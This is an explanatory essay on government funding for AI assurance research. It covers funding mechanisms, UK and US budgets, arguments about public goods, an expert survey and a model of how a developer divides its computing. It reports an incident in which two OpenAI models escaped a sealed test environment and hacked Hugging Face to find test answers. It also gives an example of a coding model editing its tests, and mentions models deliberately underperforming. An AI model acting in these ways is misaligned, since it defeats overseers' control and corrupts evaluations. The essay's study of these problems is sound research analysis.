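# Public funding for AI assurance research: whether government money changes which safety techniques get developed

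## What AI assurance research is and who pays for it

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that an AI system is safe, reliable and secure enough for a given use. A hospital needs such evidence before it lets a model read scans, and a government needs it to judge whether a new chatbot would give real help to someone building a weapon. Engineers have long had methods of producing this evidence for bridges and aircraft. The methods for AI are young, largely because nobody writes a modern AI model line by line. Developers train the model, which is a file of numbers, on huge amounts of data and learn how it behaves mostly by trying it out. Assurance research creates or improves methods for showing whether a system is safe and for making it safer.

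Governments in Britain, the United States, Canada and elsewhere now pay for some of this research. They hope, among other things, to influence which safety techniques get developed. A safety technique is a specific method for making an AI system safer or for checking that it is safe. Otherwise, the choice would be left to charitable donors and the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. It is hard to determine whether public money makes a difference, partly because governments pay in very different ways, and partly because people often mean different things when they say that money "shapes" research.

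### The research

Interpretability research studies why an AI system behaves as it does, often by examining its internal workings. For example, a researcher might record the numerical activity inside a model while it gives true answers and while it gives false ones on instruction, then train a small detector to tell the two apart from that activity alone. If the detector also picks up false answers the model was not told to give, an operator can use it as a warning that does not depend on what the model writes.

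Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended when someone tries to make it fail. The best-known technique is adversarial training, in which engineers collect prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, then train the model on them until it refuses them. Engineers repeat this process as attackers find new prompts.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* defines alignment as "making sure AI acts as intended". For example, a coding model that is rewarded in training whenever a program passes its tests may learn to edit the tests. A researcher who redesigns the reward so that the model gains nothing by editing them is doing alignment research.

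Evaluation means measuring what a system can do and what it tends to do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating "uplift", roughly how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without one. In a simple design, researchers give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, set both the same laboratory exercise, and compare the results.

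Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that software or a model meets a stated specification. An engineer might prove that a drone's controller never commands a speed above some limit, for every sensor reading within a stated range. This guarantee is far stronger than any number of test flights could provide, but it covers only what is in the specification, so the same controller could still fly the drone into a wall.

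Funders disagree about what counts as AI assurance research. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists (Kraprayoon, 2025), includes protecting model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) from theft, secure hardware, and research on how large numbers of AI agents interact. AI Forge, a US research programme, uses the term more narrowly. GovSignals lists "AI assurance" as one of the programme's four research thrusts, alongside interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Two officials' figures for spending on "assurance research" can therefore differ widely because they count different work.

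### How governments pay

The research that comes out of a funding arrangement depends directly on who chooses the question and whether the money arrives before or after the result.

With an investigator-led grant, the scientist chooses what to study. She writes a proposal, other scientists judge it against its rivals, and the agency pays over the life of the project whether or not the idea works. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, spends much of its money this way. The process is slow for a fast-moving field, and Kraprayoon wants NSF to use its existing fast-grant schemes, which skip most of the usual review, for assurance work. The memo cites a finding that more than 10% of projects under an earlier fast-grant scheme were linked to "transformative research results", but this is hard to interpret without the same figure for ordinary grants.

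In a targeted call, the funder names the problem and researchers compete to work on it. The AI Security Institute, a research body inside the UK government, launched the £5m Challenge Fund this way in March 2025. According to its *Grants* page, the institute published priority areas but was open to other topics within its remit, and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profit organisations in Britain and abroad. A member of its staff works with each shortlisted applicant on the full proposal, so the funder influences the research question a second time. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on milestones, and considers paying in advance only in exceptional cases. This is prudent with public money, but it must be awkward for a small group without reserves.

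ARPA-style programmes take their name from the US defence research agency now called DARPA. A programme manager chooses a goal, hires several teams to pursue it by different routes, and has wide freedom to move money between them or stop a project early. Teams are paid in stages and may lose later payments if they miss their targets. Britain's version is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's chair, in its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26*, describes the readiness to "redirect funding when things don't work out" as the essence of good stewardship. The arrangement depends heavily on the judgement of one manager, who can build up a neglected technique quickly or spend several years' budget on one that doesn't work.

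With a prize, the government announces a target and a sum, lets anyone try any method, and pays only when somebody succeeds. Competitors bear the cost of failing, which favours those who already have money and computers. An advance purchase commitment (economists usually say "advance market commitment") also pays only for results, but does so through a promise to buy a product at a stated price if someone builds one that meets the specification. Kraprayoon suggests such commitments for areas with clear technical milestones, and gives the example of secure computing clusters for training large AI models.

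Prizes and purchase commitments both require the government to define success in advance. It can probably do this for a hardened computing cluster, but it is much less clear that anyone could do it for interpretability. Researchers do not agree on what counts as understanding a model.

Finally, the government can employ the researchers itself. The leaders of an in-house institute choose its research questions, under ministers, and staff receive their salaries regardless of results. Such an institute can also do work that a university group usually cannot, such as testing a company's model before release. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). An in-house institute can also give grants, as the Challenge Fund shows, so a single budget line may contain more than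 one of these arrangements.

### What "shaping" research can mean

In the least demanding sense, public funding makes a difference if more research gets done than would have been done without it. Suppose a government gives a company £1m for safety tests that the company had already budgeted for, and the company moves its own £1m elsewhere. The tests take place, but the grant has produced no additional research. Economists call this crowding out. The reverse, crowding in, occurs when public money draws in private spending. The UK government relies on crowding in to defend its research budget. In its spending plans to 2029/30, DSIT (2025) estimated that each pound of public research money brings in £2 of private research money on average. That average covers every field from space to medicine, and it may not hold for AI, where companies are already spending heavily.

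Funders know that their grants may pay for research that would have happened anyway. In its rules, the Challenge Fund asks applicants for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". But applicants themselves say whether their research meets this condition, and they have an obvious reason to say that it does.

A stronger claim is that public money changes the direction of research, meaning which questions and methods researchers work on. The total might stay the same while fifty people move from one problem to another. Testing this claim requires comparing what those people study with what they would have studied otherwise, which is difficult because researchers can relabel their work without changing it. Agencies also change their vocabulary. According to its *Super Intelligence* page, NSF is adopting that term in its communications because an executive order of 29 September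 2026 directs it to. Anyone who counts American grants by keyword will find a boom in "super intelligence" research from that autumn, much of it in laboratories whose work has not changed.

The most demanding meaning is that developers or users adopt the resulting techniques, since a technique that exists only in a conference paper protects nobody. Before crediting public money with a technique now in use, an evaluator has to ask whether a company would have invented it anyway, and if so how much later. Producing a useful test two years earlier is a real achievement in a field that moves this fast. The evaluator also has to separate the research money from other reasons for adoption. For example, NIST's AI centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of US federal agencies, to support AI evaluation at the purchasing stage. If a supplier then adopts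 a publicly funded test, the grant made the test available and the purchasing condition gave the supplier a reason to run it. Adoption alone does not show how much each contributed.

A programme can succeed in one of these senses without succeeding in the others. It can add a lot of research on questions that were already popular, or open up a neglected question but produce nothing that any developer wants. A line of research can also become large while recorded grants for it stay tiny. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a July 2026 data study, found that scientific attention to interpretability was about 37 times what its roughly $1m in recorded grants would predict. I would not rely on the exact multiple, because the $1m almost certainly excludes most of what companies pay their own interpretability staff.

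### How much money there is

The UK's AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. DSIT planned to give it £66m for 2025/26 and £60m a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120m for the institute, worth $161m according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If all of that falls within the four years from 2026/27, it raises the planned budget for those years by half.

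The American counterpart sits within NIST and has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) reported the Commerce Secretary's plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its official page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which matches the terminology of the September 2026 executive order. The old abbreviation causes confusion because the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a separate body, also uses it.

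Congress gave the US centre up to $10m for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The British institute's basic budget is about eight times as large at the exchange rate above. The American figure has hardly changed since the start. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), reported the same $10m for fiscal 2024 and 2025, plus a further $10m in July 2024 from a federal modernisation fund whose grants agencies usually have to repay. They proposed $59.2m a year to cover 100 staff, $5m of computing and $20m of contracts, grants, events and travel.

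A bill that the House science committee advanced in June 2026 would authorise more for the centre, at $20m a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that level "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100m, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts NIST's AI research and measurement science at $55m, including the centre's $10m.

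Public funding for AI research as a whole is much larger. NSF invests over $700m a year, and UKRI, the umbrella body for Britain's research councils, has committed £1.6bn over four years. Some of this money pays for assurance research, but the totals don't separate it out.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a tally on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the charitable funder Longview, which directs other donors' money, moved over $60m in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. For 2026, the bulletin lists plans for $100m from Macroscopic Ventures and $20m to $40m from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That may well have been true at the time, but donors' giving has grown quickly since, and whether government still gives more in 2026 depends on which of its programmes one counts.

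Company spending is the least visible. Some of it passes through public programmes, such as OpenAI's £5.6m for the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund. Frontier developers also employ their own safety researchers, but there appears to be no published total for the cost of those teams. For scale, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts all private AI investment in the United States at $285.9bn in 2025.

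| Who pays | Amount | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year to 2029/30 | Planned budget of the AI Security Institute | DSIT |
| UK government | £120m, announced October 2026 | Additional money for the same institute | HM Treasury |
| US government | Up to $10m in fiscal 2026 | The US centre at NIST | Roll Call |
| US government | $55m in fiscal 2026 | NIST's AI research and measurement science, including the centre's $10m | *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* |
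| US government | Over $700m a year | NSF's investment in AI of every kind | NSF |
| UK government | £1.6bn over four years, 2026 to 2030 | UKRI's direct funding for AI of every kind | UKRI |
| Government, companies and others | Over £27m | The Alignment Project, some 60 projects, including OpenAI's £5.6m | UK government |
| Longview's donors | Over $60m in 2025 | Money that Longview directed | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
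| Macroscopic Ventures | $100m in 2026 | Planned donations, not yet confirmed spending | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| SFF | $20m to $40m in 2026 | Planned grants | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200m | Credits for using their models at a UK biosecurity laboratory; not cash, and mostly not assurance research | HM Treasury |
| Frontier developers | No published total | In-house safety staff and computing | None |
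| US private investors | $285.9bn in 2025 | All private AI investment, for scale only | Stanford HAI |

The rows overlap and mix budgets with plans, so their sum would be meaningless. The gap in the company row matters most. If safety work received 0.1% of American private AI investment, it would get about $286m a year, roughly three times the combined basic yearly budgets of the British and American institutes. The true share could be well above or below 0.1%.

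## The case that government must pay because companies will not

Supporters of public funding mainly argue that companies will leave certain kinds of research undone however much they spend, because most of the benefit goes to other people. This argument does not depend on the missing figure for company spending. Kraprayoon put it to the US government in the June 2025 memo for the Federation of American Scientists. Aaron Dorshow made a more urgent version in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published after a serious incident in the summer of 2026. That July, OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test.

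### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that assurance methods benefit everyone. Dorshow calls assurance science "a collective good". A company that works out how to detect deceptive answers from a model can keep the method secret for a while, but staff change jobs, and rivals can copy an idea far more easily than a data centre. Economists call benefits to people who did not pay for them spillovers, and these are the standard reason for governments to fund science. CSIS, a Washington think tank, applies the point to AI in general in *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, arguing that even firms that invest heavily tend to invest less than would be best for society.

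Competition then pulls effort towards capability. Dorshow blames market pressure, rivalry between executives, uncertain returns and pressure to stay ahead of other countries. He adds that the research is exceptionally hard because no engineer can find and correct the line of code that made a model misbehave. But difficulty alone is a weak reason for public funding. Training a frontier model is also very hard, and companies pay for it because they expect to profit.

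Some problems also have no near-term customer, and Kraprayoon names three. Understanding how new abilities emerge as models grow takes costly basic research with little immediate return. Protecting AI infrastructure from hostile states will probably take years, and companies may not coordinate on it without a clear sign that somebody will buy the result. When many AI agents interact, it may be unclear who caused a failure, so no company expects to pay the damages. The Atlantic Council, another think tank, adds that researchers outside the companies often lack the computing power to work on such problems.

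Finally, Dorshow considers philanthropy too limited in money and scope to fill the gap. He concludes that only the federal government can fund assurance research on the necessary scale. He cites as precedents the Human Genome Project and evidence that US National Institutes of Health grants increased patenting without crowding out private investment. If all these premises hold, public money funds research that would otherwise not be done.

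### A worked example

Suppose a new safety technique would cost $10m to develop and all five developers in a market could use it once it existed. Each would gain $4m, perhaps because customers would trust AI products more. A developer that paid for the technique alone would lose $6m, so none would do it. Yet the five together would gain $20m, twice the cost, not counting any benefit to the public.

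The developers could split the bill. At $2m each, every one of them would come out $2m ahead. Even three of them could do it profitably, since they would gain $12m between them. But each developer does better still if the others pay and it gets the technique for nothing. One way out is a contract that binds nobody until everybody has signed. Rivals may never get that far. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, lists distrust between competitors and antitrust law among the obstacles in Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

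The government could get the technique developed without granting the full $10m. If it offers one developer slightly more than $6m, the developer has less than $4m left to pay and goes ahead.

Now suppose one of the five developers would gain $12m, because a hospital chain has made the technique a condition of a large contract. That developer would pay the whole $10m itself and come out $2m ahead, and the other four would still gain $4m each without paying. A grant would only replace money the developer would have spent anyway.

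The general condition is short. Let c be the cost of the technique, b the gain to the developer that would benefit most, and g the grant. The developer goes ahead without help if b is at least c, and with help if b is at least c − g. A grant therefore buys additional research only when

c − g ≤ b < c

and when no group of companies and no donor would have paid instead. The research should also be worth more to society than it costs, or the grant buys something additional but wasteful.

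Competition can lead a developer to reject even a profitable safety technique. A developer has a limited number of good researchers and chips, so it compares the technique with the best other use of them. Suppose the same $10m would return $15m if spent on capability. The developer with $12m to gain from the safety technique would now turn it down, because it wants $1.50 back for every dollar. A $2m grant would achieve that return by reducing the developer's own cost to $8m. If competition does divert effort in this way, grants can add research even where a technique would pay for itself.

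In practice, only the developer knows b, and officials cannot rely on its word. They have to judge from outside evidence, such as whether customers already demand the technique.

### What experts would fund

Even where no company will pay, a government needs to know which research is worth funding. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate possible priorities in AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Kraprayoon co-wrote the survey, so it is not independent of the memo.

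The survey divided the subject into 105 areas. Respondents picked the fields they knew and rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or over $10bn of economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10m of extra targeted funding over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues then ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores, leaving out 29 that too few people had rated.

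| Area | Importance | Tractability | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest combined scores** | | | |
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 and 4 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
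| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
| **Important but hard: largest gaps between the two scores** | | | |
| Access control and hardening of interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 7 and 6 |
| How language models reason internally, and the limits of that reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3 and 4 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself to other computers | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |
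| Security of model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |

Respondents preferred practical measurement to theory. Nine of the top fifteen areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while mathematical work on why deep learning works at all ranked near the bottom. The study of how models reason appears on both of the survey's lists. It ranked twelfth overall because of a perfect score for importance, although its tractability score was below the survey's cut-off of 4.

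The exact order means little because only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, it would have fallen to third place. Scores are more reliable for areas that more people rated. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden or previously unmeasured abilities, and their scores averaged 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability.

O'Brien and colleagues are encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they recruited mainly by writing to people whose papers they had used as examples of each area. They were therefore often asking specialists whether another $10m for their own speciality would do any good.

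The survey also did not ask respondents whether a company would pay for the work anyway, so it can help a government find research with a large benefit to society but gives no estimate of b. For example, frontier developers already do work in the top-ranked areas when they test their models for dangerous abilities. O'Brien and colleagues think this work is still short of money. Of the 31 respondents who favoured it, five volunteered that the main bottleneck was funding for talented researchers.

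### Which techniques companies pay for

Kraprayoon accepts that companies will fix the AI failures that cost them money, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a self-driving car that crashes, because customers complain and courts may award damages. The memo's proposals concern the problems that companies will not fix themselves.

Trout makes much the same distinction between safety research that companies will fund and research they will not. Language models sometimes present invented claims as fact, which makes banks and other cautious customers slow to rely on them. The first company to solve this would win a lot of business, so competition pushes companies towards this kind of safety research. Companies have also extensively refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer.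 They have done so even though the basic method is public and any rival can use it. As in the example of the developer with $12m to gain, a company will tolerate a large spillover if its own gain is large enough.

Companies have less reason to prevent rare catastrophes, because a model that is slightly less likely to contribute to one probably sells no better than its rivals, and a start-up racing for revenue may not last long enough to benefit from having been careful. Trout supports this with press reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them after release, and with OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI. These examples are fairly thin evidence about a whole industry's research. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer people answered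 "much more" when the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. That is plausible, but the survey measures what researchers want rather than what companies spend.

The case for public money looks strongest where a better technique could hurt the company that paid for it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can have reason to understate their models' capabilities to meet regulatory standards. A test that exposes a model deliberately underperforming might delay a product. The developer may still want to know privately what its model can do, but has much less reason to fund a test that a regulator could use.

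Research that would require a scientific breakthrough is also a good candidate for public funding. Some experts want to replace today's methods with ones that make AI systems safe by design or provide formally verified guarantees. The money must be spent early, success is uncertain, and competitors could copy the result. Trout strongly suspects that companies do too little of this work.

Interpretability is harder to classify. It looks like the kind of basic research that Kraprayoon expects companies to neglect, yet Anthropic pays for it. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company says its safety and interpretability research will continue in-house, even as it sets up a large charitable fund for other purposes. Anthropic may expect to use the results in its products, or its leaders may care about more than profit. In either case, b is higher than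 a purely commercial estimate would suggest. A government that funds interpretability would do well to look for questions that Anthropic is not already working on.

Security accounts for most of the areas that the survey found important but hard, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that government should pay for some of these because they need large sums over many years. But work that is too expensive for a $10m grant may still have a private buyer. If thieves copy a developer's model weights, the developer loses one of its most valuable assets, so it has good reason to pay for ordinary protection itself. The argument for public money is stronger when the attacker is a hostile state, because stopping a foreign intelligence service might cost more than the company stands to lose, while the theft could do far more harm to everyone else.

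Companies sometimes fund outside research despite the temptation to let others pay. The UK AI Security Institute lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers of the Alignment Project. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models whose weights are public (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). But these contributions are small by the industry's standards, and credits for a company's own product also bring it users.

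### Whether donors could pay instead

Dorshow's premise about philanthropy is the weakest of the four. Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and now gives substantially more. Putting $10m into each of the survey's top fifteen areas would cost $150m over two years, less than Coefficient Giving committed in 2024 alone. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) shows that a single non-profit research group can now raise tens of millions of dollars.

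Donors paid for some of the expertise used in the response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate its models' behaviour, and one of them, Redwood Research, runs on a $36m grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

Much more philanthropic money may be coming. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected in September 2026 that AI wealth would add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. Anthropic has since listed and has pledged 5% of its shares to its charitable fund, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The OpenAI Foundation, whose stake in OpenAI was worth about $130bn in October by Olson's account,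 has made "AI Resilience" one of its first three programmes. Most of the new money will probably go to other causes, since the foundation also funds medical research and Anthropic has suggested that its fund might address the effects of AI on jobs. But even 1% of Berger's figure would be $400m a year, several times the budget of any government AI safety institute.

A better objection to relying on donors is that their money depends on the success of the companies whose products the research examines. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen suspects that major individual donors and employees of AI companies have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Chen asked several people familiar with the field how likely the leading developers were to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and one would have guessed more than 10%. A fall of that size could cut off funding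 for many safety researchers at once. Stan similarly argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly relies on those companies' valuations. Tax revenue could also fall in a crash, but it comes from the whole economy.

Government may not have to pay even when single companies and donors will not. Trout suggests making developers buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a mutual insurer that they own together. The insurer would have a reason to fund safety research because it would have to cover the losses, and every developer would contribute through its premiums. Car insurers already jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles withstand crashes. In the worked example, the five developers would share the cost, and none could leave it to the others. Trout concedes that an insurer would not fund speculative techniques unrelated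 to its customers' current products, and still regards public grants as essential.

### What the memo proposes

Kraprayoon wants the White House science office and the NSF to name assurance and security as research priorities and to publish a yearly survey of progress. A new AI Frontier Science Fellowship would support doctoral students and recent PhDs with money, computing and placements in government laboratories. It would also recruit researchers for fixed terms to run the NSF's fast grants for assurance work, giving the agency some people who know the field well.

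The fellowship would cost about $40m a year including the grants, or $5m to $10m as a pilot. Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could start by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money to assurance and security. At the NSF alone that would be at least $35m to $70m a year, so agencies could pay for the full fellowship without a new appropriation, at the expense of other AI research. Unlike an ordinary grant to an established group, the fellowship could increase the number of people able to do the work.

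The largest proposal is a research consortium led by DARPA and the NSF. The government would pay for staff and set the direction, universities would supply researchers and laboratories, and AI companies would contribute engineers, computing credits and access to their models. Flexible contracts would spare members much of the usual procurement procedure. Companies would keep full commercial rights to the results, while the government could use them without limit for its own purposes. This could work well for the five developers in the example, since each would contribute and public money would cover the shortfall.

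But the memo's case for why companies would join is hard to reconcile with its case for public funding. Kraprayoon says that companies need security solutions to win regulated customers, and that the consortium would give them government-funded researchers "working on their deployment challenges". Companies have the most reason to pay for that work themselves. To fund research that companies would not otherwise pay for, the consortium's managers would often have to turn down the projects its corporate members want most, while relying on those members for models and computing power.

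## The case that public money is too small, too slow and too far from the leading models

A government could fund exactly the research that companies neglect and still change very little. Its grants may be tiny beside what developers spend, the results may arrive after developers have moved to newer models, and the researchers may never get to study the systems that matter. Jay Obernolte raised the problem of size when he called $20m a year "insufficient" for the US centre. Kraprayoon raised the problem of speed in calling for faster NSF grants, and Anthropic makes the argument about access. Obernolte and Kraprayoon wanted more or quicker public money, but someone who accepts all three points might reasonably conclude that governments should not expect much from such funding.

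### Size

Anthropic disclosed what it spends on computing when it published its accounts in October 2026, before listing its shares. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports a bill of $5.6bn for the second quarter of 2026. Moving 1% of that to safety research would provide $56m a quarter, or about $220m a year, nearly three times the basic yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

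| Public money | In dollars | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Challenge Fund award (£200,000) | $268,000 | 6 minutes |
| US centre at NIST, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | 4 hours |
| The Alignment Project, all projects (over £27m) | $36m | 14 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute, basic yearly budget (£60m) | $80m | 32 hours |

The gap between public funding and the leading companies' spending is widening. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing bill quadrupled in a year, from $1.39bn in the second quarter of 2025. Even with October's additional £120m, the British institute will not grow nearly as fast.

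Gan also cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. If research uses half of the company's computing, that comes to roughly $170m a quarter, twice the British institute's basic annual budget. This dollar figure is shaky, because Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for a single week, and it leaves out salaries. But it gives a first idea of in-house safety spending, for which there is no published total.

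A shift in computing would also cost Anthropic more than the bill for chips. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing spend in the first half of 2026, and its second-quarter revenue was $11.6bn, so each percentage point that served customers brought in over $400m a quarter on average. Anthropic would presumably drop its least valuable customers first, so giving up one point would cost less than that, though probably still more than $56m. Taking the point from research might cost even more. Gan infers that Anthropic values research computing above the revenue it could earn, because the company seems to keep back computing that customers would pay for. To buy such a shift with grants, a government would have to match these sums.

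In one respect, the comparison understates what public money can do, because grants mostly pay for people, and a researcher with a good idea may need very little computing power.

### Speed

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the leading models with an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Models set new records in September and December 2024, at the end of March 2025, and again sixteen days later. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

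Suppose a funder takes six months from opening a call to making an award, and the project then runs for two years. The frontier would advance 35 points at that rate before the project ended, more than three times the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini and its o3. By then, a finding about how o1-mini misbehaves might be mostly of historical interest. Working out what to fund also takes time. O'Brien and colleagues sent the first invitations for their survey on 21 December 2024 and published it in May 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both set records in between.

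AI development may also speed up. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. Gan cites forecasts that AI will take 9 to 18 months to go from being able to automate coding to outperforming top experts. On those forecasts, a two-year project that began when AI could first automate coding would finish after AI had begun to outperform top experts.

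How much slow funding matters depends on the research. A study of one model's behaviour is out of date within months, while a method that works on several generations of models remains useful. Some funders can also redirect a programme part-way through, as ARIA did with Safeguarded AI. An investigator-led grant is harder to redirect because the agency has already agreed to the research question.

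### Access

Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems, and its research institute now applies the same reasoning to studying AI's effects on security and the economy. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it helps justify building frontier models. But some questions, especially about what happens during training, do require a developer's cooperation.

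For example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) includes an experiment that bears directly on whether a model can help to align its successor, and that nobody outside Anthropic could have run without the company's consent. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent tried to improve an early version of a slightly stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could only create training data. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best one used around 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit that puts models through scenarios designed to draw out bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

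Computing is a less serious obstacle than access to unreleased models, because a government can rent computing from cloud providers, but none of them offers half-trained Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. The shortage of computing that the Atlantic Council describes among outside researchers is therefore mainly due to a lack of money. That may change, since Epoch AI thinks the top developers could hold a much larger share within a few years.

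### How a developer divides its computing

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model that helps to show how much weight outside money could have. It gives a developer's computing three uses:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share of computing that goes to capability research, s the share for safety research, and i the share that serves customers. The shares add up to one, so any extra computing for safety must come from customers or capability research. In the baseline, capability research gets 50%, safety 5% and customers 45%, and AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months.

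Capability research has diminishing returns in the model. Halving its share of the developer's computing delays the end of the period by only about four months, partly because total computing keeps growing. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing, since a developer learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

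A regulator then tries to minimise the probability that humans lose control of AI, while limiting how much service customers lose. Taking computing from customers reduces their service now but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing that capability research will eventually release.

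Gan's main finding is that the better source of computing for extra safety work depends on how much of that released computing customers can use. If customers would end up with more than 63.5% of all computing, they should give some up for the safety work. If they would end up with less, capability research should also give some up. Once capability research takes more than about 64% of the total, slowing it loses so little time that it should give up computing in any case. At least 73% of Anthropic's recent computing spend went on something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that capability research should give up the computing. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

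The model has no outside funder, but its learning formula gives a rough idea of what one could add. If the British government spent its institute's entire basic budget on safety computing for a developer of Anthropic's size, the safety share of the developer's computing would rise from 5% to about 5.4%, and safety learning would speed up by just under 2%. If the developer itself shifted one percentage point of its computing to safety, safety learning would speed up by about 5%.

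Better safety methods look much more powerful than extra computing. Gan starts with a 75% probability of losing control, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the best plan that takes computing only from customers, more than a third of all computing goes to safety at the start, and the probability falls to 51%. It also falls to 51% in a variant where no computing is moved but safety research is one and a half times as productive.

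These numbers come from one pessimistic scenario and are not forecasts, and a single grant is unlikely to make a whole field 50% more productive. Still, if the model is roughly right, public money will do more by funding research into better methods than by paying for more of a developer's computing. It should also come early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger that follows.

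### What automated research changes

If AI agents can do safety research cheaply, a small grant might pay for much more of it. Chen and colleagues tested this in their main experiments on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's rules).

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour on a single GPU, and shared the result so the other four could build on it. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions, and one further benchmark was hidden from them entirely. The top method for every failure beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models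 up to 4.7 times as large, which is some evidence that a method can outlast the model it was developed on, although even these were far smaller than frontier models.

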